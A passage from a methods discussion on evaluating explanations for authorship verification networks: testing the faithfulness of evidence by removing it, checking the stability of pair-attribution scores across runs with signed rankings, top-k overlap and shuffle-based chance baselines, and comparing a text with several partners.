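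Researchers can compare style features, written explanations and pair scores directly by testing them all with the same kind of edit. For several hundred pairs of texts, they could use each method to identify the strongest piece of evidence, then remove that evidence from one text at a time and then from both. The most faithful method would be the one whose evidence, when removed, changed the score most relative to random edits of similar size.

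Researchers could also compute pair scores for newer verification networks. In Kirby's ModernBERT network, a dot product between two text vectors would split exactly into scores for pairs of positions, but assigning these scores to words would require a method that traces them back to the input.

### Stability of pair scores

The procedure for testing attention rankings across runs also works for pair scores, with some changes. Every run must compare the same two texts and use the same kind of reference input. As with attention rankings, it is best to compare only runs that give similar results. Even networks that largely agree on the score for two sentences can distribute it differently over the word pairs, as Möller and colleagues show with examples. Their networks differed in architecture as well as training, so the examples don't show how much retraining alone would change the pair scores.

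Unlike attention weights, pair scores can be positive or negative. Ranking pairs from the most positive score to the most negative tests whether the evidence for and against a match is consistent across runs, while ranking them by absolute value tests only whether the same pairs mattered. The first ranking is more useful for a verdict, because a pair that supports a match in one run and contradicts it in another is a serious inconsistency.

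Two runs can agree on single words but disagree on pairs. Suppose both texts contain "cuz" and "&", and the two runs give the following scores.

| Pair | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| cuz – cuz | 4 | 0 |
| & – & | 4 | 0 |
| cuz – & | 0 | 4 |
| & – cuz | 0 | 4 |

Every word has a total of 4 in both runs, so a comparison of single words would find perfect agreement. But run A matched identical forms, while run B matched each form with the other, perhaps because both are signs of informal writing. A linguist would describe these reasons differently, so researchers should report separate correlations for word totals and for pairs.

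As with attention weights in long texts, top-k overlap is more informative than Kendall's tau over all 79,524 pairs, and a table summed by category may be more informative still. The scores are far from independent because they all come from the same 564 word vectors, so a significance test that treated each pair as a separate observation would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Researchers can estimate chance agreement by shuffling the words of each text in one run and moving each word's scores together, which preserves this dependence.

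Another control is to compare the same review with several partners. If the totals for its words hardly change from partner to partner, they mostly reflect the review itself, much as AdHominem's attention weights do. High agreement between runs would then do little to explain why the network matched that review with a particular partner.
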